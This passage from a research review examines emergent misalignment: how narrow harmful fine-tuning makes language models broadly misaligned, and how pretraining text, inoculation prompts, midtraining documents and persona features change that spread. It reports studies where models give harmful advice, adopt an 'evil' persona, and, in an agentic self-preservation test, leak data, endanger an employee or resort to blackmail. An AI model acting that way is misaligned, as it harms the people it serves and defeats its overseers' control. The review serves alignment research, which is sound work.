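Strong steering did more damage to general language prediction in the model with forum text, raising its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the other model. But with medium steering, its loss was 2.85 and its toxicity score was 8.2, so it was still less toxic than the other model at a similar loss. The benefit of steering was greatest at around 10% forum text and shrank beyond that. Li and colleagues don't expect that percentage to hold for other models.

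The experiment has no placebo control, such as an equal amount of text from a rude-looking but harmless forum. Posts from 4chan have their own slang, subjects and layout, so the model may have learned a direction for that forum, and steering away from that direction would also reduce toxicity. Adding the forum text also increased total training by up to a quarter.

Li and colleagues removed an unwanted behaviour but didn't fine-tune the models to add one, so it is hard to predict from their results how far a narrow unwanted behaviour would spread. If toxicity overlaps less with other concepts, fine-tuning on one toxic behaviour should disturb unrelated behaviour less. But a distinct direction for toxicity in general might also make it easy for fine-tuning to make the model toxic in every context.

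### Inoculation prompting

Labels added to the fine-tuning data can also change the effect of narrow fine-tuning. In inoculation prompting, researchers put an instruction to show the unwanted trait before each training example, then test the model without the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this with harmless traits, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded the training examples, the model later answered ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals.

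They then fine-tuned models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and the third statements of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow habit without the instruction, so they had learned it.

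An instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed, as did an arbitrary string of characters. Any explanation therefore has to involve the instruction's meaning, since adding text alone wasn't enough.

The inference account offers one. Return to the careless and careful writers, and suppose that either kind would write bad code 90% of the time if told to. Then:

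P(careless | bad code, instruction) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

When an instruction asks for bad code, the code no longer gives any information about the writer, so it shouldn't change predictions about the writer's advice. Tan and colleagues give a more general explanation, that an instruction makes the examples less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change. The two explanations lead to similar predictions here, and both fit the finding that insecure code framed as teaching material causes less misalignment.

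Another of their experiments comes closer to manipulating an association. They first trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Inoculation prompts that relied on this invented link worked only after this training. The association therefore changed how far a later habit spread, but it was created by fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the habits were harmless matters of style.

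A model trained with the instruction can also retain the unwanted behaviour and show it when a cue is present. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, after which 54.0% of its answers were misaligned. When the training data included the "malicious, evil" instruction, the rate was 11.3% in tests without the instruction and 53.4% in tests with it. A higher learning rate removed the benefit. Dubiński and colleagues also found misalignment after inoculation when the test prompts resembled the training context.

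### A label that gets its meaning in midtraining

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined labelled documents with narrow harmful fine-tuning. They took a pretrained model with 120 billion weights and added a new token to its vocabulary to name a "quarantine" mode. They then midtrained it on data that included 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs behave badly in this mode and normally outside it. According to the documents, researchers permit the bad behaviour in this mode so that they can study it.

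After ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, with a prompt placing it in quarantine mode. A comparison model received the same prompt and advice but none of the special documents. Without the prompt, the midtrained model gave harmful advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for the comparison model. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rates were 0.17 and 0.41.

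The prompt was the same for both models, so its wording can't account for the difference. Documents about rogue AIs or malicious users also reduced the effects of the risky-advice training, even though they weren't specifically about risky advice. The model apparently treated different kinds of misconduct as one mode of behaviour.

But the narrow and broad rates fell by similar proportions. The ratio of the broad rate to the narrow rate is 0.81 for the midtrained model and 0.84 for the comparison model. These are raw rates from different tests, so the ratio is only a rough guide to relative spread. The similar ratios suggest that the label reduced both bad advice and other misconduct outside quarantine mode, with little sign that it separated the two.

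The method didn't work reliably with models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts similar to the fine-tuning ones brought back some misalignment even without the new token. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced the broad effects about as much as this method did, and the narrow habit more. The reported error bars reflect variation across five versions of the advice dataset, which differ in writing style, but not across repeated midtraining runs.

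### How contrasting examples shift the credit

A label works partly because some of the training text lacks it. Clarke and colleagues use a regression model to explain why this kind of contrast mattered in their bird-name experiment. In the model, the request to name a bird and the name Michael are the two possible causes of the old-fashioned style.

For each example, the model predicts the amount of the trait as

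y = β₁ × (bird request) + β₂ × (Michael) + error

It uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Clarke and colleagues assume that the request is a much stronger feature than the name inside the network. Crediting the request therefore takes a smaller coefficient and costs less in penalty. The share of the trait credited to the name is

L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

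Here nₚ is the number of archaic examples and n꜀ is the number of contrasting ones. The constants a and c are the penalties on the request and the name, respectively, expressed as numbers of examples, and a is much smaller than c. The value q measures how closely the contrasting requests resemble the archaic ones, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same kind of request.

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With the 600 archaic examples of the experiment, the regression gives:

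| Contrasting examples | Credited to bird requests | Credited to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3% |
| 1,000 modern bird names | 29% | 20% |
| 20,000 modern bird names | 2% | 28% |
| 20,000 unrelated examples | 90% | 3% |

The penalty prevents the model from learning the rest of the trait. General questions don't ask for a bird, so only the share in the last column can affect their answers. These percentages are shares of the trait and don't predict how many answers will show it. In the actual experiment, the persona rate stayed below 10% with up to 1,000 contrasting examples and rose from 3,000 onwards.

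The type of contrast mattered roughly as the model predicts. In training sets of 5,000 examples, 200 of them archaic, the persona appeared in 74.3% of Gemma's answers to questions mentioning Michael when the contrasting examples gave the modern names of the same birds, and in 32.0% when they gave other names from the same book that are still in use. In separate runs that used general instructions as the contrast, the rate was at most 0.5%.

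A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. Its training data tied a mark in the corner to the answer "7" for some digits. When the mark appeared on other digits, the classifier answered "7" 9.8% of the time if it had trained without contrasting examples, and 60.5% of the time if its training data included 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled copies of the first group of digits. Adding 9,000 correct examples of the other digits instead gave only 6.2%. This comparison controls for the amount of clean data, because it adds just as much without the relevant contrast.

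Measurements of a language model's internal activity also fit the explanation. In a related experiment where the trait was answering in German, training without contrasting examples shifted the activity slightly towards German whatever name was in the prompt. Training with contrasting examples produced a shift about six times as large when the name was Michael and close to zero for other names.

The regression is only a rough model, though. It predicts that no number of archaic examples alone should link the trait to the name, but in the German experiment, 50,000 examples without contrast were enough to create such a link in Gemma. It also leaves out the training algorithm. With a simpler algorithm than the usual one, the 19th-century persona appeared about equally often with and without the name Michael.

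Contrasting examples also affect which traits a label absorbs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a new token meant to absorb an unwanted trait sometimes also absorbed part of a wanted one. A larger pool of clean examples fully restored the wanted trait in two of three weak cases. In the third, the share of answers showing it rose only from 7.8% to 26.5%.

### What each study measured

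The experiments that changed pretraining and those that tested for the spread of a narrow habit hardly overlap:

| Study | What varied | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Labels in pretraining | Language-understanding tasks | Baseline behaviour; only accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Maini and colleagues | Rewritten text, refusals, moral lessons and a tag in pretraining | School maths | Baseline, and loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning |
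| Li and colleagues | Toxic share in pretraining | Detoxification | Baseline, and ease of removal |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents about a label in midtraining | Harmful advice | Broad transfer |
| Tan and colleagues | Instructions in fine-tuning | Insecure code and two other datasets | Broad transfer |
| Clarke and colleagues | Contrasting examples in fine-tuning | Archaic bird names | Broad transfer |

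Tice and colleagues pretrained models on different corpora and then fine-tuned them on narrow harmful data. They varied the amount and kind of text about AI in the corpora but did not label it.

Conditional pretraining would suit the missing experiment well because every model could train on the same text, apart from the markers. One corpus would have accurate markers, another would have the same markers in random order as a placebo, and a third would have none. Prevalence and co-occurrence within the text itself would be equal in all three. Using models as small as those of Korbak and colleagues would also allow many pretraining seeds, provided that such small models show broad transfer at all.

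### Reweighting one part of a corpus changes the rest

Clarke and colleagues didn't test pretraining, so applying their result to a corpus is partly guesswork. But contrast matters even in a simple count. In the invented corpus used earlier, 1,600 of 1,000,000 documents contained both careless code and harmful advice, and the PMI was 3 bits. Suppose a researcher deletes 500,000 documents that contain neither and leaves the rest unchanged. Harmful advice still appears in 16% of the documents with careless code, but its share of the whole corpus doubles from 2% to 4%, so the PMI falls to 2 bits.

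A deletion of realistic size matters less if the deleted text is unrelated to the behaviour in question. Removing 9.3% of the corpus in this way, about the share that Tice and colleagues filtered out of pretraining, would lower the PMI only to about 2.86 bits. Deleting text close to the behaviour is likely to matter more. Suppose the corpus also has 90,000 documents with sound code, 900 of which contain harmful advice. Then 2.5% of all documents with code contain harmful advice, close to the average for the corpus. Deleting the sound code raises the figure to 16%, and code of any kind becomes a sign of harmful advice. The sound code had the same role as the modern bird names, because it showed that code in general wasn't the cause.

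A placebo removal should therefore leave the natural contrasts intact. Deleting good code to match a deletion of bad code would equalise the amount of text but change what the remaining bad code indicates. Exchanging passages between documents can also create unintended associations. If harmful passages taken from documents with careless code all went into documents about gardening, the model could learn to associate gardening with harmful advice. The receiving documents should cover many subjects, and the researchers should check the new associations as well as the one they meant to break.

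## Adding the association after pretraining

Researchers can take an existing pretrained model, train copies of it on new documents that create different associations, and then give every copy the same narrow fine-tuning. This avoids rebuilding the corpus and takes a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. Such experiments show that an added association can steer what a model learns from fine-tuning, although the effect varies considerably between models. They can't show that associations in natural text cause the broad transfer seen in ordinary models, because every copy keeps whatever it learned in its original pretraining.

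### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The main example is *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Developers usually teach this behaviour through example conversations, but the same examples can fit several lessons. Li and colleagues therefore added a midtraining stage, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

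To illustrate the method, they wrote two specs containing the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the pretrained model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about one of the specs. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on conversations that express the cheese preferences. These conversations are consistent with either value, or with just a taste in cheese.

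In tests unrelated to cheese, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, and the copy trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with four training seeds.

Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference. But documents full of pro-American values might only shift the baseline, making a model more pro-American whatever fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues therefore trained control models on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese conversations. These models showed the intended values less strongly, so the cheese conversations seem to have strengthened those values. A full difference in differences also needs models that never read the documents,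 with and without the cheese conversations.

### The same experiment on six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran all of these combinations on six open models, following the original method as closely as the published materials allowed. For each value, they calculated the difference in differences D, with the documents as the added link and training without the cheese conversations as the control. These are the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

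| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent, which is fair, but there is probably a real effect in some models. Seven of the twelve intervals lie above zero, none lies below it, and the average effect is about 6 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between seeds, and some of the difference between models may be due to chance.

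A positive D doesn't always mean that the cheese habit spread, either. After training on the pro-American documents, OLMo gave fewer pro-American answers with the cheese conversations than without them. Its D was still 9.2 because the documents reduced the drop, which must have been more than 9 points in the copy that wasn't trained on them.

The design also changes both the link and how often each value appears, because only one set of documents is full of pro-American values. A cleaner design would discuss both values equally often in both sets and change only which one explains the cheese, so any remaining difference would have to come from the link.

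### Appearing together is not enough

The cheese documents pair a preference with a value and use the value to explain the preference. Li and colleagues tested whether the explanation matters. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those*, they found that mentioning values and behaviours together in the training data isn't enough, and that the documents have to present the behaviour as a direct consequence of the value. The Decoder gives no scores for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether the effect disappeared without the explanation or only shrank.

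If the result holds, it counts against any hypothesis stated in terms of co-occurrence. Two sets of 10,000 documents that all mention cream cheese and affordability would have the same PMI between the two topics, even if only one set included an explanation. Yet only the set with the explanation would steer the fine-tuning. Co-occurrence would therefore be insufficient in the amounts tested, though a much larger quantity of unexplained text might still work.

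A richer notion of association may avoid the problem. On the inference account, fine-tuning on the cheese preference should change a model's values only if the preference is more likely in an AI with the value than in one without it.

Suppose the documents describe one AI that likes cream cheese and, separately, cares about affordability. Even before the cheese conversations, the model then assigns a high probability, say 80%, to an AI caring about affordability. But the documents include no AI that lacks this value, so they give no reason to think that the preference for cream cheese depends on it. The probability therefore stays at 80% after the cheese conversations.

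An explanation supplies the missing comparison, since an AI that likes cream cheese because it is cheap presumably wouldn't like it otherwise. If the preference has a probability of 0.9 with the value and 0.1 without it, fine-tuning on the preference raises the probability that a model has the value from 50% to 90%. Fine-tuning adds nothing when the documents lack this comparison, although both sets mention the preference and the value equally often.

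So the failure of mere co-occurrence doesn't rule out an association defined as a dependence between traits across different agents. The arithmetic models of Joshi and colleagues support this version. None of their equations explained why an agent was truthful, but the agents differed, and models trained on consistent agents extended each new agent's habit. Contrast between agents may therefore have the same effect on a model as an explanation.

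Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the unexplained documents contained. If they described a single AI with both traits, the calculation above applies. If they described many AIs, some with both traits and some with neither, they contained the dependence without explaining it, and its failure to affect fine-tuning would be evidence against the richer notion too.

The notion of an association could also become so broad that no result could refute it. A sentence that explains a preference by a value is itself a pattern in text, so anything a model learns from it could be called an association. Researchers can prevent this by measuring the link before fine-tuning. They could give each midtrained model a description of an AI that prefers cream cheese and a matching description of one that prefers Brie, then compare how likely the model is to continue each with a statement about affordability.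 If only the documents that explain the preference produce a gap in likelihood, the broader notion remains tenable. If documents with and without the explanation produce the same gap but only one set steers fine-tuning, the explanation has an effect that a learned dependence alone can't produce.

The ablation makes it harder to explain how web text could produce emergent misalignment. Web pages with careless code rarely attribute it to the author's cruelty. Novels and news reports about hackers do offer such explanations, but they seldom include the code. But the differences among the web's huge number of authors may make such explanations unnecessary.

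### Traits that belong to one character

Kutasov and colleagues had a related hope for documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. They expected that if a model learned about the whole character in detail from these documents, fine-tuning it on some of the traits would lead it to show the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this idea with invented rules, which the model could hardly have learned in its original pretraining.

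In one test, an AI assigns crews to trading ships under a charter, and seven of its clauses can decide the choice of crew. The midtraining documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning examples depended on only five. On cases decided by the other two, the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy midtrained on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rates were 37% and 26%.

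These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with an equal amount of descriptive text. That complicates the cheese result. The descriptive documents also presented following the charter as the AI's purpose, so an explanation seems to have less effect without examples.

The other test used "Python 4", a fictional programming language. Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about its rules, then fine-tuned them on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that demonstrated four of the rules. This table shows how often the models used four other rules when a problem called for them:

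| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 47.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 59.6% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6% | 49.6% |

Copies that hadn't read about Python 4 hardly ever used these rules, before or after the training, so D is negative, between about −25 and −37 points. The documents described all eight rules as part of the same language, but training on four of them made the copies that had read the documents use the other four less often.

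The inference account doesn't predict a large rise here, because the prompts already specified Python 4 and left little to infer about the language. It doesn't predict a large fall either, but the models may have learned not to follow rules that never appeared in the fine-tuning programs. Although the documents gave the habits a strong shared source, the habits didn't change together.

### Harmful actions by agents

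Li and colleagues also tried their method on a safety problem. Their test resembles the one in which Claude resorted to blackmail, but the harmful options include leaking data and endangering an employee. Midtraining on a spec about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on ordinary conversations that fit the spec, lowered the average rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on such conversations with written reasoning, but without the midtraining, lowered the rates to 14% and 48%, respectively.

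Li and colleagues compared specs with the same five rules. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced harmful actions, and so did adding more detailed rules.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the spec. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. These are rises of 25 and 21 points, or about 2.0 and 0.9 in log-odds. The documents lowered the starting rate but did not reduce the effect of the bad answers on harmful actions. However, the model without the documents may have had less room to rise, since its 65% was close to the 67% measured before any of this training.

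### Compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to use documents to link compassion for animals with the identity of an AI assistant. They generated 5,400 documents that promote animal welfare and connect it with AI, and 5,400 that promote it without mentioning AI. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. The copy trained on the AI-linked documents gave noticeably more compassionate answers about animals.

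Brazilek and Tidmarsh built their AI-linked documents around the claim that good assistant training by itself gives an AI empathy for other species. Because the documents make this attribution explicitly, the method does not contradict the cheese ablation, even though Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe it as creating statistical co-occurrence. A test of co-occurrence alone would need documents that mention AI assistants and compassion without connecting them.

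Another experiment compared training on about 2,500 documents with training on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs, starting from a version of Llama that had already been through assistant training. The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife, and another language model graded the answers. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40.4%. The document-trained model had learned from about 27 times as many tokens, so the format may not explain the gap.

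The advantage didn't last. The scores were 47.9% and 41.7% after 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, and 52.2% and 51.7% after 5,000. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, report that their documents' benefit persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may matter, because they added the documents to a model that was already an assistant.

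They also compared the animal documents with documents about urban density, produced in the same way. The animal documents led to higher scores on the animal test (55.7% against 44.8%) and to more compassionate answers about humans on a separate 15-question test. The difference in answers about humans remained after ordinary instruction training. Concern for animals seems to have spread to people, but the documents themselves produced this change. No narrow fine-tuning followed, so the study can't show whether the added association changed how a habit learned later would spread.

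### What remains from the original pretraining

In a midtraining experiment, researchers add a new link to a model that already has its natural links, then compare it with a model that has only the natural ones. Subtracting one result from the other removes whatever the natural links contribute. Suppose a habit spreads by 20 points in an ordinary model and by 26 in a midtrained one. D is 6 whether those 20 points came entirely from associations in web text or entirely from the training method. Pretraining from scratch can distinguish these cases, because researchers can build a corpus without the natural link and see how much of the 20 points remains.

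In discussing emergent misalignment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh write that the associations between insecure code and malevolent behaviour "must depend on beliefs that these are connected", formed in pretraining. That may be true, but it is the claim under dispute, and their experiment doesn't test it because the link they added was between AI and compassion.

The cheese experiment offers weak evidence that natural associations matter. Its documents connect cheese with affordability, but its tests concern art, transport and fashion. The model presumably learned what counts as affordable in those areas during its original pretraining, so the habit may have spread through the one added association and then through many natural ones. Testing the role of the natural associations would require changing the original corpus.

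The size of a midtraining effect is also a poor guide to how large an effect natural text would have. In their safety experiments, Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents about a single spec, whereas a natural association is scattered through a far larger corpus. Timing also matters, as Tice and colleagues showed by adding documents about AI late in training.

Midtraining is in some respects better than pretraining on altered corpora. All the copies start from the same pretrained weights, so differences between pretraining seeds can't be mistaken for an effect of the documents. Midtraining also takes less compute, so researchers can repeat it several times and use much larger models than they could pretrain themselves. Size may matter, because the smallest model Baines and colleagues tried on the shipping task, with 4 billion weights, showed no effect of midtraining at any dose.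 But repeating the midtraining on one pretrained model doesn't show how another would respond, and the six models in the cheese experiment responded quite differently from one another.

Researchers might try to weaken a natural link between carelessness and cruelty by midtraining a model on documents about careless programmers who are kind and honest. If fine-tuning on insecure code then caused less broad misalignment, the documents might have weakened that link, or they might have added a new link between carelessness and kindness, which then steered the fine-tuning much as the cheese documents did. The scores after fine-tuning would look the same in both cases.

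## Predicting transfer from finished models

Measuring a model's internals requires no new pretraining and might reveal more than test scores about why a behavior spreads. Researchers can predict fairly well where harmful answers will appear after narrow fine-tuning, and they have found internal features that cause or prevent those answers. But they haven't traced the features to the text that produced them, so these methods can't replace pretraining on an altered corpus.

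### Distance from the fine-tuning data

The measure of similarity in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, mentioned earlier among the rival explanations, is a distance. Li and colleagues gave a model the prompts from a harmful dataset before fine-tuning it on them, and recorded its internal activity in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt. The average of these records, μ, represents the dataset. For a test prompt x with activity h(x), the distance is:

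distance = 1 − cos(h(x), μ)

They calculated the distance for 822 real requests to chatbots, chosen because a model could plausibly answer them harmfully. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers for harm. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the closest prompts always drew the most harmful answers. The same models showed almost no correlation before fine-tuning (−0.07), so the closest prompts weren't simply the ones that draw harmful answers from any model.

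The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and averaged the harm scores in each bin, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the highest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and an open-ended request leaves more room for bad advice. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where it wasn't strongly related to distance.

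Distance also failed to predict some large changes. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of a question, the harm scores varied widely between versions, but their correlation with distance was only −0.06 to −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's harm scores predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but finding that direction requires fine-tuning the model first.

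Nadaf tried a different forecast, calculating how far the first step of fine-tuning would move the model towards a harmful answer on each test question. This correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the movement he measured later in training. However, a first step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than a first step on insecure code did. The forecast therefore seems to measure mostly how easily any training changes the model's answer to a question.

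Two prompts can produce similar activity in a model for reasons other than the corpus, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't show what caused the transfer. Shared words and punctuation would produce somewhat similar activity even in a network with random weights. The models that Li and colleagues measured had also already been through assistant training, which could have made the activity for different kinds of request more similar.

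### A line shared by different models

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict how much a habit spreads from how well the model learned it. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights on harmful advice about medicine or extreme sports, and separately on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then compared the rate of the habit in the trained topic, p_in, with its rate in another topic, p_out. The two followed a straight line after a probit transformation:

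Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For each of 14 pairs of topics, one line fitted all five models closely, with an R² of at least 0.9. Lines fitted to four models predicted the fifth less well, with a median R² of 0.67 for harmful advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 from sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

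This relation could provide a scale for comparing corpora. Suppose that models from two corpora follow lines with the same slope, 0.8, but with intercepts of −0.5 and −0.9:

| Harmful advice in the trained topic | Other topics, linked corpus | Other topics, unlinked corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 30.9% | 18.4% |
| 84% | 61.8% | 46.0% |

On the probit scale, the gap between the corpora is 0.4 in every row, which is consistent with a baseline shift that persisted through fine-tuning. If breaking the association reduced the spread itself, the unlinked line should have a lower slope. In percentage points, the same gap grows from about 5 to about 16, so a researcher using that scale might conclude that the habit spreads further in the linked models.

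The slope also avoids a problem with relative spread. If both rates start near zero, relative spread in the unlinked models rises from 0.28 in the first row to 0.55 in the last, although all three rows lie on one line. A corpus that only made the habit easier to learn could therefore seem to make it spread further. To estimate slopes, researchers would fine-tune each pretrained model at several strengths, fit a line to each model's results and compare the average slopes between corpora. They would still need the control fine-tuning from the two-by-two design to find where each line starts.

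Mukherjee and colleagues tested advice on other topics, such as cooking and home repairs, and the line might not hold for questions about ruling the world. The low end of the line also depends on the number of test questions. A rate of zero has no finite probit, so they add half an answer to the count of harmful answers. With no harmful answers, the rate is therefore recorded as 0.2% for 256 medical questions but 0.6% for 85 social questions.

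The five models share a line even though they include several families trained on different corpora. Those corpora probably all contain a lot of web text, and with it the same associations, so the shared line doesn't show that the pretraining corpus hardly matters. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't vary the corpus, but they cite earlier work on classification in which pretraining did move the line.

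They found that fine-tuning different layers changed the slope, even when the corpus stayed the same. The slope for advice on home repairs was 0.63 when they fine-tuned only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they fine-tuned only the last three. Low-rank updates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had much less effect. The spread therefore depends partly on which layers are fine-tuned, so a comparison of models from different corpora needs to fine-tune the same layers in each.

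### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One of these features represented a toxic persona, and changing its strength controlled the misalignment.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each model on good and bad answers about medicine, law and security, and identified the features that were more active in the copies trained on bad answers. From these they selected about 30 per model whose descriptions suggested traits such as manipulation or mockery. When they amplified these features one at a time in well-behaved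 models, about a fifth caused misalignment. The strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil", produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad answers.

Randomly chosen features from the same pool had almost no effect, so disturbing the model arbitrarily isn't enough to produce the result. But how much a feature shifted in fine-tuning didn't predict how much misalignment it caused, so a large shift is poor evidence that a feature is responsible for the spread.

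Nadaf's persona directions give stronger evidence of a cause that exists before harmful fine-tuning. As described earlier, blocking them during training prevented both broad misalignment and the narrow habit that the training was meant to teach. Adding them to the original model's activations raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing them only after fine-tuning, as the model wrote its answers, eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The directions therefore seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for expressing it.

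He took these directions from four domains, one of them code. In each domain, contrasting reckless and cautious speakers gave a four-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces of different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

The association explanation would predict this overlap if a reckless coder also tends to give reckless advice, but the wording of the prompts could explain it more simply. Nadaf's prompts described the speaker as reckless in every domain, and the word means much the same in medicine as in code. A model could learn that meaning without learning that the same people are reckless in both. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped even more across domains, at 0.80, probably because formality looks similar whatever the subject.

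### When these representations form

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether such representations form before assistant training, using 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They had each checkpoint continue texts about a character called Alex, described as either malicious or harmless, and subtracted the average activity in one case from the average in the other.

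The difference gave a usable "evil" direction after only 0.22% of pretraining. Adding that early direction to the finished assistant's activations also made its answers more evil. At least some persona representations therefore form long before assistant training, but they keep changing. The early direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the one at the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean identical directions.

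Moskvoretskii and colleagues leave open which parts of the corpus create these directions. Their early formation doesn't rule out the rival explanations, because a general idea of harm might form early if it is common and simple, whether or not the corpus links careless code with cruelty. Nadaf suggests changing the pretraining data to break the correlation between an author's traits in different domains, which would amount to building the unlinked corpus described earlier.

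### Whether there is one misalignment direction

Li and colleagues question whether a general misalignment direction exists. For each fine-tuned model, they calculated a direction from the difference in average activity associated with misaligned answers, then compared these directions between models. In OLMo, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular (−0.04).

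They also removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice. This raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. A single direction shared by both models would not produce this result.

Part of the disagreement with Nadaf comes from the datasets. He compared three misaligned models, all trained on advice, and their shifts in activity agreed closely, at 0.90. Li and colleagues also found close agreement between advice datasets. In their experiments with Qwen, the direction from medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with one from statements of odd tastes in ordinary conversation. When they rewrote those statements as code, the cosine fell to −0.12. Format therefore seems to affect the directions a great deal, as it did the rate of misalignment.

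The geometry may account for some of the rest. The directions from advice and code could be perpendicular and still lie within one persona subspace of four or more dimensions. To test this, researchers could extract the subspace and both misalignment directions from the same model, then calculate how much of each direction falls inside the subspace. They could also block the subspace while fine-tuning on insecure code, in a model where that code causes substantial misalignment. If blocking worked and both directions lay mostly inside the subspace, the two sets of results would be compatible. This would not explain the rise to 15.3%. Perhaps the insecure-code direction was suppressing misaligned answers in the medical model.

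Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. They also compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary models told to be evil. Harm fell as prompts got further from the training data in the fine-tuned models, but had no consistent relation to that distance in the models told to be evil. This counts against a persona that is equally active on every prompt, but not against one that fine-tuning activates more strongly on some prompts than on others.

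Neither view establishes what role the corpus plays. Advice and code mostly appear in different places on the web, so a model could learn separate representations of bad advice and bad code from its corpus. But the separation could also come from assistant training, or from differences in how a network processes code and prose.

### From features back to documents

Vetter and colleagues looked for text associated with 23 features that they had found to cause misalignment. For each feature, they ranked a million web documents by the feature's average activation. The top documents included fan pages about villains, first-person accounts of abuse and coercive control, and sarcastic political blogs. These themes mostly concern people and fictional characters, which fits Tice and colleagues' finding that removing text about AI didn't prevent emergent misalignment.

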